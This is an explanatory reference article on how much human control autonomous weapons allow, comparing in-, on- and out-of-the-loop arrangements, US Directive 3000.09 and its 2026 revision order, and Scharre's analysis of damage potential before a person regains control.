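# Human control of autonomous weapons: in, on and out of the loop, and the window after activation

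## The three arrangements of control and the window after activation

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once a person has activated it, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many such weapons are old, and some are crude. The ICRC classes as autonomous mines, the rapid-fire guns that defend ships against missiles, the systems that shoot down rockets aimed at a tank, and certain loitering munitions (expendable flying weapons that search or wait over an area before diving on a target). Some newer autonomous weapons use artificial intelligence, but the definition does not require it.

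People usually sort autonomous weapons by what a human does while the weapon is running. A person may have to approve each strike (in the loop), may only be able to stop strikes (on the loop), or may do neither (out of the loop). This sorting leaves out the window after activation, which is how long, over how large an area and how many times the weapon can strike before it needs a person again. Two weapons with the same label can have very different windows.

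### The steps of a strike

A strike starts with detection, when a sensor picks up a radar echo, a warm shape or the noise of a propeller. Identification then determines what the object is, such as a tank rather than a tractor. Selection determines which of the identified objects to hit. Engagement is the use of force, such as firing a gun or launching a missile. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) gives a longer list that also includes tracking, aiming, ranking the targets, timing the shot, homing and detonation.

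Armed forces automated several of these steps long ago. The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the sound of a ship's propeller. The torpedo homed by itself, but the submarine's crew had already picked the ship. This is why most definitions of an autonomous weapon are based on only two functions, "select and engage", which mean picking out a particular target and applying force to it. The ICRC's definition excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target somebody has already defined.

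How much control a human has over a machine has little to do with how clever the machine is. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a mine and a toaster both work by a simple switch, with no human involved once they are set, and that the mine is more dangerous because of its task.

Activation is the human act after which the weapon can strike on its own, such as launching it, laying a mine, or changing the mode of a gun that was already running. From then on, a match between the weapon's sensor readings and a target profile triggers a strike. The profile is the stored pattern of signals that the weapon treats as a target. The ICRC's examples of profile features include the shape of a type of military vehicle, its infrared or radar signature, and its speed and direction. A mine's profile can be just a certain weight on a plate.

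### In, on and out of the loop

The definitions that most later writers repeat or adapt come from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic to argue for a ban. In slightly plainer words than the original:

- In the loop: the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command.
- On the loop: the weapon selects targets and delivers force by itself while a human operator oversees it and can override it.
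- Out of the loop: the weapon selects targets and delivers force with no human input or interaction.

The first two arrangements differ largely in what happens when the person does nothing. The strike goes ahead if the human is on the loop, but not if the human is in the loop.

The line between on and out of the loop is much less clear. Human Rights Watch applied the term "fully autonomous" to some weapons with a human on the loop, where supervision is so limited that the weapon is effectively out of the loop. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, treats the difference as one of degree, since a weapon may allow oversight and yet work in situations where no human could keep up. Its examples include Phalanx, a US Navy gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and Iron Dome, the Israeli rocket defence. But Human Rights Watch describes an Iron Dome operator who receives a recommended response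 and must decide at once whether to give the command to fire, which counts as a human in the loop under the 2012 definitions. The two descriptions therefore place the same system at opposite ends of the scale. Government categories, such as the US Defense Department's "semi-autonomous", do not remove the difficulty.

The term "loop" is older than the debate about autonomous weapons. In control engineering, a loop is a circuit in which sensors send readings to a controller, the controller drives motors, and the sensors measure the result. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA that divided control systems into closed loops without a human and systems with "a human in the loop".

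The idea of a human who mostly watches comes from work on remote-controlled machines, particularly that of the engineer Thomas Sheridan. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan describes supervisory control, in which a person gives a computer goals, constraints and plans, the computer carries out the task with its own sensors, and the person receives reports and steps in when needed. Its original purpose was to get around signal delay. Experiments in the 1960s had shown how badly people manipulate a distant arm when signals arrive late, and the same problem arose in space with the early lunar lander Surveyor. Supervisory control also helped where there was no delay, because a machine sometimes had to react faster than its distant operator could, for instance to avoid dropping something. Weapon designers also have to deal with poor communication links and too little time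 for an operator to react.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces the drawing of the loop to a 1978 paper on undersea machines by Sheridan and two co-authors. The drawing shows a circuit of sensors and motors that can run without a human, and a longer circuit that includes one. The machine was to act alone only for short periods and under restricted conditions. Armed forces later applied the vocabulary to aircraft. In a plan covering 2009 to 2047, which Human Rights Watch quotes, the US Air Force predicted that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring how machines carried out certain decisions.

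In 2026 both DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, and Wilson and colleagues argued for dropping the image of the loop, at least for most of its present uses. One of DiNapoli's objections is that the loop sets no threshold for how much a human must contribute, so a person who presses "approve" without looking is as much in the loop as one who studies the target for an hour. Another is that nobody can say where a given loop begins and ends. In his example, a driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop includes steering the car and choosing to switch the system on, but on the loop if it includes only the regulation of speed and distance, even though the driver does the same things in both cases.

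Wilson and colleagues distinguish a control loop, in which instructions flow back to the machine, from an information loop, in which someone is only kept informed. A colleague who asks to be "kept in the loop" expects news and does not normally expect to act on it. They mainly criticize the use of the metaphor for civilian decision-making software, in which they find no return path for instructions, and they accept it for Sheridan's machines. A drone with a working radio link is much closer to one of those machines, so this part of the criticism applies less to weapons. Their broader point still applies, because the label does not specify what the person can see, when the person can intervene, or whether the intervention has any effect.

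The disputed standard of "meaningful human control" is supposed to supply those missing facts. But Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, finds that phrase too vague as well, and warns against counting a kill switch as control if the user will never touch it.

### The window after activation

The window opens at activation and closes when the weapon can no longer apply force without new human input. Its three dimensions are time, area and number of strikes. The ICRC wants a treaty to limit all three, which it calls duration, geographic scope and scale.

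The dimensions can vary separately. A mine may stay live for years, but it covers one spot and strikes once. A ship's gun in automatic mode may fire at many targets in a few minutes, all close to the ship. For a weapon that flies and searches, the area it can cover grows with time. One that flies at 185 kilometres an hour with a sensor covering a strip two kilometres wide can search up to 370 square kilometres in its first hour, and up to another 370 in its second.

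A window can close in several ways:

- The weapon runs out of ammunition, or destroys itself in its only strike.
- Its fuel or battery runs out.
- It reaches a built-in time limit that no one has renewed.
- A person recalls it, switches it off or puts it back into a mode that requires approval.
- The enemy destroys it, or it crashes.

Only recall depends on somebody noticing that something is wrong, and for a distant weapon it also depends on a link. The Block IV version of the American Tomahawk cruise missile, for example, has a link and can take a new target in flight, but "fire and forget" missiles cannot be recalled after launch. Jamming, distance or terrain may cut the link. A human who was on the loop is then out of it, unless the weapon's designers made it hold fire when the link drops. Operators of ship and base defences are better placed because, as Scharre and Horowitz note, they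 sit beside the system and can physically disable it. Even they may be too slow to prevent the first wrong shot, but they can prevent later ones, so for very fast weapons supervision is mainly a way to close the window early.

During the window, the user does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when, or where. This would be true even if its sensors were perfect, because the user chooses only a target profile, an area and a period. The weapon strikes if and when something that fits the profile appears in that area during that period, which depends on the traffic, the enemy and anyone else nearby. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon set to attack utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Civilians fleeing in similar trucks could also trigger it.

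A cruise missile can fly for several hours, and its user may have no view of the target at the moment of impact, so they may not know that somebody has walked into the building. But the user does know which building the missile will hit, and roughly when. With an autonomous weapon, the specific target is undetermined until the sensors find a match.

### One drone under each arrangement

An invented case shows how the label and the window interact. An operator sends a drone with two missiles to search an area ten kilometres square for mobile rocket launchers. The target profile is the shape and heat of a launcher. The drone takes off at minute 0 and reaches the area at minute 20. Its missiles take half a minute to reach a target, and nobody can recall them in flight. If the drone can fire without approval, a built-in limit stops it from doing so 60 minutes after activation. At minute 31 a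 real launcher drives into view. At minute 47 a crane lorry drives into view, and it looks the same to the drone's sensors.

| Minute | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | The drone begins to search. It cannot fire. | The operator switches on attack mode. The window opens. | The operator switches on attack mode and has no further contact. The window opens. |
| 31 | The drone sends a picture. The operator studies it for two minutes and approves. The window opens at minute 33 and closes on impact. | The drone sends a picture and starts a 15-second countdown. The operator lets it run, and the drone fires. | The drone fires. Nobody sees a picture. |
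| 47 | The operator recognises a crane and refuses. | The operator recognises a crane with four seconds left and stops the shot. | The drone fires at the crane lorry. It has no missiles left, and the window closes on impact. |
| 60 | The operator calls the drone home. | The operator calls the drone home. The window closes. | The empty drone is already flying back. |
| Total window | Half a minute | 40 minutes | 27 and a half minutes |

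In the first column, the operator decides whether to attack a particular vehicle at that moment. In the third, the operator decided at minute 20 to allow attacks on anything shaped like a launcher, anywhere in a hundred square kilometres, for up to an hour. In the middle column, the operator makes the same broad decision but keeps a chance to correct it.

The supervised drone also has the longest window of the three, because the operator who saved the crane lorry left the drone with a missile to fire. The unsupervised drone did its damage and was harmless by minute 48. So the length of a window doesn't show how well a person controls what happens inside it, and an arrangement's label doesn't show how long its window will be. The operator on the loop saved the lorry with four seconds to spare, over a link that happened to be up. If the enemy had jammed that link at minute 45, the second and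 third columns would show the same strike, unless the designers had made the drone hold fire on losing contact.

### Where to draw the loop: an air-to-air missile

The drone was easy to label because the example specified what the loop covered, which real weapons do not. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card made with the British defence ministry's science laboratory, uses the example of the AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot's own radar finds an aircraft, and the pilot establishes by various means that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a chosen volume of sky, turns on its own small radar, picks up the aircraft, works out a course to intercept it and destroys it. A human is in the loop if the loop covers the pilot's decision to launch, but not if it covers only the missile's guidance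 after release.

Scharre and Horowitz place air-to-air missiles that lock on only after launch firmly in the loop, mainly because of how pilots use them. Such a missile carries no data about the particular aircraft the pilot has in mind. It flies to a point and searches for anything that meets its parameters. Pilots therefore aim and time the launch so that, when the seeker turns on, the only aircraft in its field of view are the ones they mean to hit. At long range the pilot has no image of the target and relies on radar data, altitude, speed and identification signals, but still chooses a specific aircraft or group of aircraft.

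This seems right for a missile used as intended, but it makes the label depend on tactics, which can't be determined by inspecting the missile. If another aircraft strays into the field of view, the seeker makes the final selection. The window is easier to agree on. It opens at release, lasts for the missile's short flight, covers the patch of sky in front of the seeker, and allows one strike.

Scharre and Horowitz in effect use the window to distinguish homing missiles from loitering munitions. They say the sensor and software may be no more sophisticated in one than in the other, and that the chief technical differences are flight time and the area covered. They compare two weapons that both destroy radars. The American HARM missile has a range of 90 kilometres and a top speed of over 1,200 kilometres an hour, which gives it about four and a half minutes in the air. The Israeli Harpy, a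 loitering munition, has a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, and can stay in the air for at least 2.7 hours. A crew that fires a HARM with no particular radar in mind will most likely waste it, but the Harpy was designed to be launched that way.

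## How governments define the categories, and which weapons fall between them

The officials who decide whether to build and field a weapon use their own government's definitions, which don't exactly match the three arrangements. The most detailed public definitions are in the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It replaced a 2012 version, which made the United States the first country to publish such a detailed policy. The directive applies only to the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and not to the CIA, which has also used armed drones. The Congressional Research Service (2026), a research office of the US Congress, pointed out in March that states have no agreed definition for use in international talks.

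### The three American categories

Directive 3000.09, which never mentions a loop, defines a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The definition is close to the ICRC's and includes weapons that a person supervises, which the directive calls operator-supervised. Their operators must be able to step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon has failed.

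A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may still do much by itself, including finding and identifying possible targets, ranking the selected ones, timing the shot and homing in. The category also includes missiles that lock on after launch, like the AMRAAM, if pilots use the tactics that Scharre and Horowitz described. It matches their account because Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 directive.

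Semi-autonomous corresponds roughly to a human in the loop, and operator-supervised to a human on the loop. But the definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous overlap. An autonomous weapon *can* select targets alone, while a semi-autonomous weapon is *intended* to hit only targets an operator has selected. A weapon that can select its own targets, but whose owner never intends to let it, fits both definitions.

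### Why the directive does not require a human in the loop

The directive's central rule requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not require a person to approve every strike.

The rule covers what the design makes possible and does not set when anyone must exercise judgment. A commander can do so before activation by choosing the target profile, area and period. In the invented example of the drone hunting rocket launchers, even the operator who switched on attack mode and then lost all contact had made such a judgment. Whether it was enough would depend on the meaning of "appropriate", which the directive does not define.

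The directive also sets out a procedure for approving autonomous weapons, including unsupervised ones, which would make no sense if it banned them. When the new version came out, Michael Horowitz, by then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters that "the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," according to Breaking Defense (2023).

The Pentagon's standard for human judgment is deliberately vague. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article, cites a 2016 statement in which American diplomats told the United Nations that the right level of judgment varies with the environment in which a weapon operates. This argument has some merit, because a gun crew with seconds to stop a missile cannot do what a drone operator with an hour can do. A single fixed level would be too strict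 for the gun crew or too lax for the drone operator. But without a threshold, an outsider cannot tell whether a particular weapon meets the standard.

Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) makes this complaint and adds that nobody has explained who decides what is appropriate. It also objects that the new version of the policy deletes several references to "control". A Pentagon official told campaigners that the department wanted to avoid questions about how control differs from judgment. The two differ in the window after activation. A commander may have judged carefully when activating the weapon but have no way to act on second thoughts, and only the word "control" covers the ability to do so.

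Another of Human Rights Watch's objections is weaker. The directive aims to reduce "unintended engagements", and its 2023 definition of this term includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage". Human Rights Watch's quotation stops before that phrase, and the organisation fears that the definition covers only attacks on the wrong target, leaving out unintended harm to people nearby. The directive does not aim for zero failures, however. In its glossary, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission.

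### The rule on time and area

The directive is more specific about the window after activation. Testing, training and doctrine must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area that match what the commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't do that, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

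The 2012 version of the directive limited only time. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, a commentary on the changes, Scharre (2023) concludes that the department can no longer field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. That seems right, but the bounds are whatever the commander intends. The directive sets no maximum, so a commander who intends a drone to hunt across a whole province for two days has set a timeframe and an area. It also doesn't mention the number of strikes, the third dimension of the window, although a clause on "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" leaves room for a limit. The wording is also softer than in 2012, when the directive required the same measures to "ensure" the result.

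A weapon that has lost its link cannot get input from its operator, so it can comply only by stopping. The directive, which is the main American policy on autonomy, excludes mines, although they have some of the longest windows of any weapon. It also excludes unguided munitions, cyber capabilities and munitions that an operator steers to the target.

### The lost-link rule that disappeared

The Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) explicitly required designers to ensure that, if communications failed or became poor, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle would not start attacking targets that no authorised operator had selected. The 2023 version has no such rule. Neither Human Rights Watch nor Scharre, who comments only on the changes he finds most significant, discusses the omission.

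Removing the 2012 rule on lost links may have changed little in practice. Under the 2023 directive, a drone designed to pick its own targets when its link drops has an autonomous mode, so it generally needs approval from senior officials. Senior officials could also approve weapons that broke the 2012 rule. Still, that rule gave engineers a plain instruction about the most predictable way of losing contact with an operator, and they now have to work it out from the definitions.

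The old rule also never applied to supervised weapons that were already allowed to select targets. For those, the best protection is the glossary's definition of an operator-supervised weapon, which requires that operators be able to intervene even after a failure. The glossary lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Together, these definitions imply that a drone that keeps firing when the enemy jams its link is autonomous but not operator-supervised, so the exemptions for supervised weapons should not apply to it. This is an inference, and the department has not stated it as a rule.

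### Who reviews which weapons

Autonomous weapons normally need approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must agree, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. These officials check, among other things, the scope for human judgment, the limits on time and area, the risk to non-targets, and the legal review.

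Many weapons skip this senior review, although ordinary procurement rules and legal reviews still apply to them:

| Weapon and intended use | Closest arrangement | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no intended autonomous mode | In the loop | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending bases or crewed vehicles and ships from sudden or massed attack; strikes objects only | On the loop | No |
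| Operator-supervised, defending deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels; strikes objects only | On the loop | No |
| Autonomous, using only non-lethal, non-kinetic force (such as some electronic attack) against objects | On or out of the loop | No |
| Operator-supervised, for any other use of force, including against people | On the loop | Yes |
| Unsupervised, for any other use of force | Out of the loop | Yes |
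| Mines | Out of the loop | The directive does not apply |

In 2023 the US Defense Department widened the exemptions that let some defensive weapons skip special approval. Previously, a supervised weapon qualified only if it was at the base or on the crewed vehicle it protected, which put people close enough to shut it down by hand, the one way of stopping it that an enemy can't jam. The weapon may now be elsewhere on the network, so people need not be nearby. Scharre points out that the department could put Aegis, the combat system that defends US Navy warships, on an uncrewed vessel without special approval. He also notes that the exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles isn't limited to sudden or massed attacks.

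Other changes made the policy stricter. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. The department must also record why it considers a weapon exempt. Horowitz told reporters that the policy does not cover early laboratory work and experiments, but a prototype put into operational use counts as fielded.

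The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Any one of the four reviewing officials may now request a waiver, whereas the 2012 text required the reviewers to ask together. The 2012 waiver could not remove the legal review. The new waiver drops that limit, although a separate clause still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews. A waiver leaves the basic rule on time and area in force but removes the senior officials' check that a weapon obeys it.

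How often any of this happens is unknown. In 2019 a spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Officials have since declined to discuss individual weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), so an outsider can't tell whether the process has ever stopped or changed one. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) offers some indirect evidence of how the department follows its own rules. It describes an October report by a congressional watchdog on weapons and other projects with AI capabilities. Officials acknowledged that these projects did not always closely follow the department's guidelines for AI. Directive 3000.09 incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which requires that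 people be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

### A tank formation that scatters

The semi-autonomous category depends on what an operator has selected, which can be a single vehicle or a "specific target group". The 2023 directive defines this term for the first time, as a discrete group such as a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft. A general class of targets, or a particular model of tank, does not qualify. Scharre considers the definition the most significant clarification in the document.

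Just Security describes a case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have split up to find cover. The definition does not settle whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

A tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes. If the tanks scattered at once, they could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres before the swarm took off. Suppose the drones recognise tanks by shape and heat, so they can tell a tank from a lorry, but not a tank that was in the formation from one that arrived later with another unit. They are then searching an area for a type of vehicle, which the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon excludes. The weapon was semi-autonomous when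 it took off and became autonomous in flight, although its software did not change.

A commander could reply that he chose these tanks, that targets always try to escape, and that a homing missile doesn't become autonomous because an aircraft swerves. This is a good answer as long as something tracks the tanks, such as a reconnaissance drone that follows each one and sends its position to the swarm. Once the track is lost, nothing connects the swarm's targets to the commander's choice. It would be sensible to draw the line there, but the directive doesn't draw one at all. Just Security adds that if the drones then broke the laws of war, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original target was responsible.

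The rule on time and area helps somewhat. If the commander keeps the swarm within two kilometres of the last sighting, the search area shrinks to under 13 square kilometres and the drones will meet fewer of the wrong tanks, but they will still select the targets.

Even when a formation stays together, an attack on it can fit the idea of a human in the loop poorly. One decision to attack a group of 30 tanks can authorise a swarm to make 30 strikes, over however long it takes. A person has selected the targets, but nobody has looked at each one before the weapon hits it.

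### Drones that could act alone

Policy can also keep a person in the loop of a weapon that could operate without one. The Switchblade 600, a loitering munition from the American company AeroVironment, is a minor example. Earlier versions could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the data link. But operators largely flew the munition themselves and gave up control only for the final dive, so its autonomy was limited to homing in on the target.

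The Altius 600 and 700, drones made by another American company, Anduril, are a better example. With the company's Lattice software, they can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group under one operator. Just Security reports that an Altius can carry out the whole mission by itself, and that Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". Yet in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that once the drone has found a possible target, the operator must still decide whether to engage or abort, which puts the operator in the loop.

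The evidence on the Altius comes from its manufacturer, and Just Security warns that contractors use whatever terms win contracts. If the account is accurate, the Altius fits the American definitions of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It can select and engage targets without an operator, but its users intend it to strike only targets an operator has approved. The directive classifies such weapons by intention, so one with no mode "intended" to be autonomous skips the senior review, even if its software could operate autonomously.

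The categories may then differ only in a setting and a standing order. Commanders need specific approval to change either in a way that takes the weapon outside the exempt uses. This is a real restraint, but a deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent case. An army under heavy jamming has reason to want such a change, and Ukrainian intelligence describes one Russian drone, the V2U, as already choosing its own targets. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, and says there are no known reports to the contrary. That interpretation goes further than the text, which makes authorisation depend on a review whose results the department does not publish.

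### China's narrower definition

China defined autonomous weapons very differently in a position paper it submitted to the UN expert group on the subject in April 2018. The paper lists five basic characteristics: the weapon is lethal, it acts without human intervention or control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns from its surroundings, extending its abilities beyond what people expected.

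Under this definition, a weapon that can be switched off falls outside the category, which clearly excludes a supervised naval gun such as Phalanx. The Harpy, which is arguably autonomous under the American definition, is probably excluded too, since it attacks only radars and does not learn. Mines are also excluded because they don't learn. A treaty that banned only weapons with all five characteristics would ban almost nothing that armies now use. The American definition covers many more weapons, but the policy based on it prohibits none of them, so the breadth of a government's definition is a poor guide to how much it restricts.

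### The revision ordered in June 2026

These definitions came into public dispute in February 2026, when the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic clashed over the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons, among other issues. "Fully autonomous" is not a category in Directive 3000.09. It could mean everything the directive calls autonomous, including guns and interceptors that a crew supervises, or only weapons that nobody can stop. Two parties could therefore agree to restrict "fully autonomous" weapons and still disagree about most of the weapons affected.

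It is also unclear how far the directive covers a model like Claude. The policy applies to weapon systems and excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. Software at a headquarters might select targets while people fire ordinary missiles at them, and each missile would look semi-autonomous. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that the department should treat the software that combines sensor data and chooses targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would close a gap, because a person who approves a long list of machine-selected targets may contribute very little to the selection.

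The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires the department to issue an updated directive within 90 days and review it every year. Previously, the department only had to reissue, update or cancel a directive every ten years. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers, but it does not specify how the three categories or the rule on human judgment should change.

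One of the memorandum's requirements could even push towards more supervision. All AI that national security agencies adopt must be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. A drone that nobody can communicate with after launch would seem to fail this test, unless fixing its software after the mission counts as corrective action.

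The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although waivers of up to a year are possible. The text names no company. In practice, only the government, not the software's maker, would be able to switch off a weapon during the window after activation.

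A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the new version would prevent attacks on friendly troops and civilians. Gallego (2026) warned that an enemy might trick hastily fielded weapons into causing such incidents so that allies would close their bases and airspace to American forces. He credited the 2023 directive with ensuring that weapons work as intended and can be stopped, which slightly overstates its requirements. The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" and requires a weapon to stop when it exceeds its limits, which is different from guaranteeing that a person can always stop it.

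The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. As of 5 December, there was no reliable public report that the department had issued the revision, or that it had formally missed or extended the deadline. It may have finished a new version without publishing it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, describes the department's plans for a new command to speed up the use of drones and robots, but does not mention a new directive. The command is due to reach its first stage of operation by 1 October 2027. The latest public rules for the weapons it will use date from January 2023.

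## Theory: how much harm is possible before a person regains control

Directive 3000.09 requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will stay within its commander's limits, but it gives no way to estimate the harm if that confidence proves wrong. Scharre had already suggested a way to think about that harm in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). The paper leaves law and ethics aside, assumes that the weapon normally works, and examines how much damage it can do when it fails.

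### Damage potential

In Scharre's account, control over an autonomous machine has two parts. The operator must be able to predict what the machine will do in the place where it operates, including when it will fail, and must be able to correct it if the prediction turns out to be wrong. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing weapon can do before a person corrects it or it stops by itself. It depends on:

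- the hazard of the task, which includes the size of the warhead, the type of target and the surroundings
- the time between the failure and the correction
- the speed at which the weapon strikes
- the amount of ammunition it carries
- the area it can reach

An intercontinental bomber carrying 18 tonnes of bombs could do far more damage than a small drone with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous.

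The three arrangements of control matter here mainly because they change how long it takes to correct a mistake. A person in the loop may approve a wrong strike but can refuse the next one. A weapon with a person on the loop keeps striking until that person reacts, and one with people out of the loop keeps striking until something else stops it. Scharre compares the human in the loop to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast, and he doesn't claim that a human prevents the first mistake.

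He illustrates this with four weapons that hunt radars: the HARM missile, the Harpy loitering munition, and two imaginary drones that carry several missiles and can return to base. Suppose all four have the same sensor, and the same fault makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The HARM flies for a few minutes and can hit a wrong target only if one is in front of its seeker during that time. The Harpy searches for hours and is more likely to find a wrong target, but it can destroy only one. A fully autonomous drone could fire all its missiles at wrong targets, perhaps over 8 to 24 hours. A drone that needs approval for each shot could search for just as long, but its damage potential would be close to the HARM's.

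This argument is about the worst case and doesn't settle which weapon does less harm overall. Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control. It could then kill fewer people by mistake over a whole war, even if each failure were larger. Scharre still worries more about the large failures, because many wrong strikes at once could cripple an army's own forces or turn a crisis into a war.

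### Why testing does not remove the problem

Scharre doubts that engineers can find every fault before a weapon enters service. If they could, damage potential would matter much less. He relies on the "normal accident" theory of the sociologist Charles Perrow. In a complex system, parts interact in ways the designers did not foresee. In a tightly coupled system, a failure spreads from one part to the next before anybody can step in. Perrow argued that accidents in systems with both properties may be unlikely on any given day but are inevitable over a long enough period.

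His main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where the operators could intervene the whole time but did not know what was wrong. Within 13 seconds of the first failure, several automatic safety devices had started and the operators had responded. But they took eight minutes to discover that a valve that should have been open was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another valve was stuck open. A repair tag hid one indicator light, another light had failed, and the control room had some 2,000 alarms.

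Reactors are an imperfect comparison for weapons because a reactor operator has to find the right valve, while a weapon's supervisor can order a ceasefire without knowing the cause of the fault. This makes correction faster if it is safe to cease fire, but a ship's crew can't safely do so when missiles are approaching.

Software adds its own faults. Scharre cites estimates of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code across the industry, and 0.1 to 0.5 after rigorous testing. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest rate would leave about 2,000 errors. Most would be harmless, but some show up only in conditions nobody tested. The computers on eight F-22 fighters shut down as the aircraft crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. A weapon also has an enemy looking for such faults, which is not normally true of a nuclear plant.

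Even a very low failure rate can produce many failures if there are enough encounters. A weapon that attacks a friendly aircraft in one encounter out of 10,000 would make about 100 such attacks in a million encounters. According to a Pentagon advisory board that Scharre cites, the possible encounters between Patriot air defences and friendly aircraft numbered in the millions during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

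The best counter-evidence comes from organisations that run dangerous machines with very few accidents. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE, and as of 2003 no submarine certified under the programme had been lost. It therefore seems too strong to say that accidents are inevitable in every complex system on any timescale that matters to its users. But Scharre doubts that many different armed forces could apply such standards to all their autonomous weapons, and this seems right, because an army that buys thousands of drones will not inspect each one as thoroughly as a submarine.

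### A simple model of wrong strikes

The following formula shows how some of these factors combine. It is this reference's own illustration, not Scharre's, and the numbers in the example are invented.

**Wrong strikes before control returns = the smaller of M and r × t**

M is the number of munitions the weapon carries, and r is the rate at which it strikes. The time t is either the weapon's built-in time limit or the time a person needs to notice the fault, decide to stop the weapon and transmit the command, whichever is shorter. These three steps correspond to sensing, decision-making and intervention, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) treats as the parts of any control loop. Any of them can fail alone, for example when the warning arrives late or the command comes at the wrong moment.

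This example uses a weapon with 12 munitions that strikes once every 10 seconds. A fault present from activation makes every strike wrong. The last column assumes that 50 identical weapons are active and that the same fault affects them all at once.

| Situation | Time t | r × t | Wrong strikes, one weapon | Wrong strikes, 50 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An operator stops the weapon after 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 3 | 3 | 150 |
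| No link for 30 minutes, no time limit | 30 minutes | 180 | 12 | 600 |
| No link, 60-second time limit | 60 seconds | 6 | 6 | 300 |

In the second case the weapon has time for 180 strikes but runs out of ammunition after 12. This takes two minutes, so a ten-minute time limit would not prevent any wrong strikes, and only a limit shorter than two minutes would help. A faster strike rate can also leave a supervisor too little time to act. If the weapon struck once a second, it would run out after 12 seconds, and an operator who needed 30 seconds to intervene would be too late to prevent any strikes.

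The last column reflects what Scharre calls aggregate damage potential. Identical weapons usually run identical software, so a flaw or successful hack that affects one is likely to affect the others. The figure of 150 also assumes that somebody can stop all 50 weapons at once. If one operator had to stop them one at a time, starting after 30 seconds and taking two seconds for each, the command would reach the last weapon after 128 seconds, when it had already used all its ammunition. But the total would be much lower if the weapons took off one by one and the commander grounded the rest after the first mistake.

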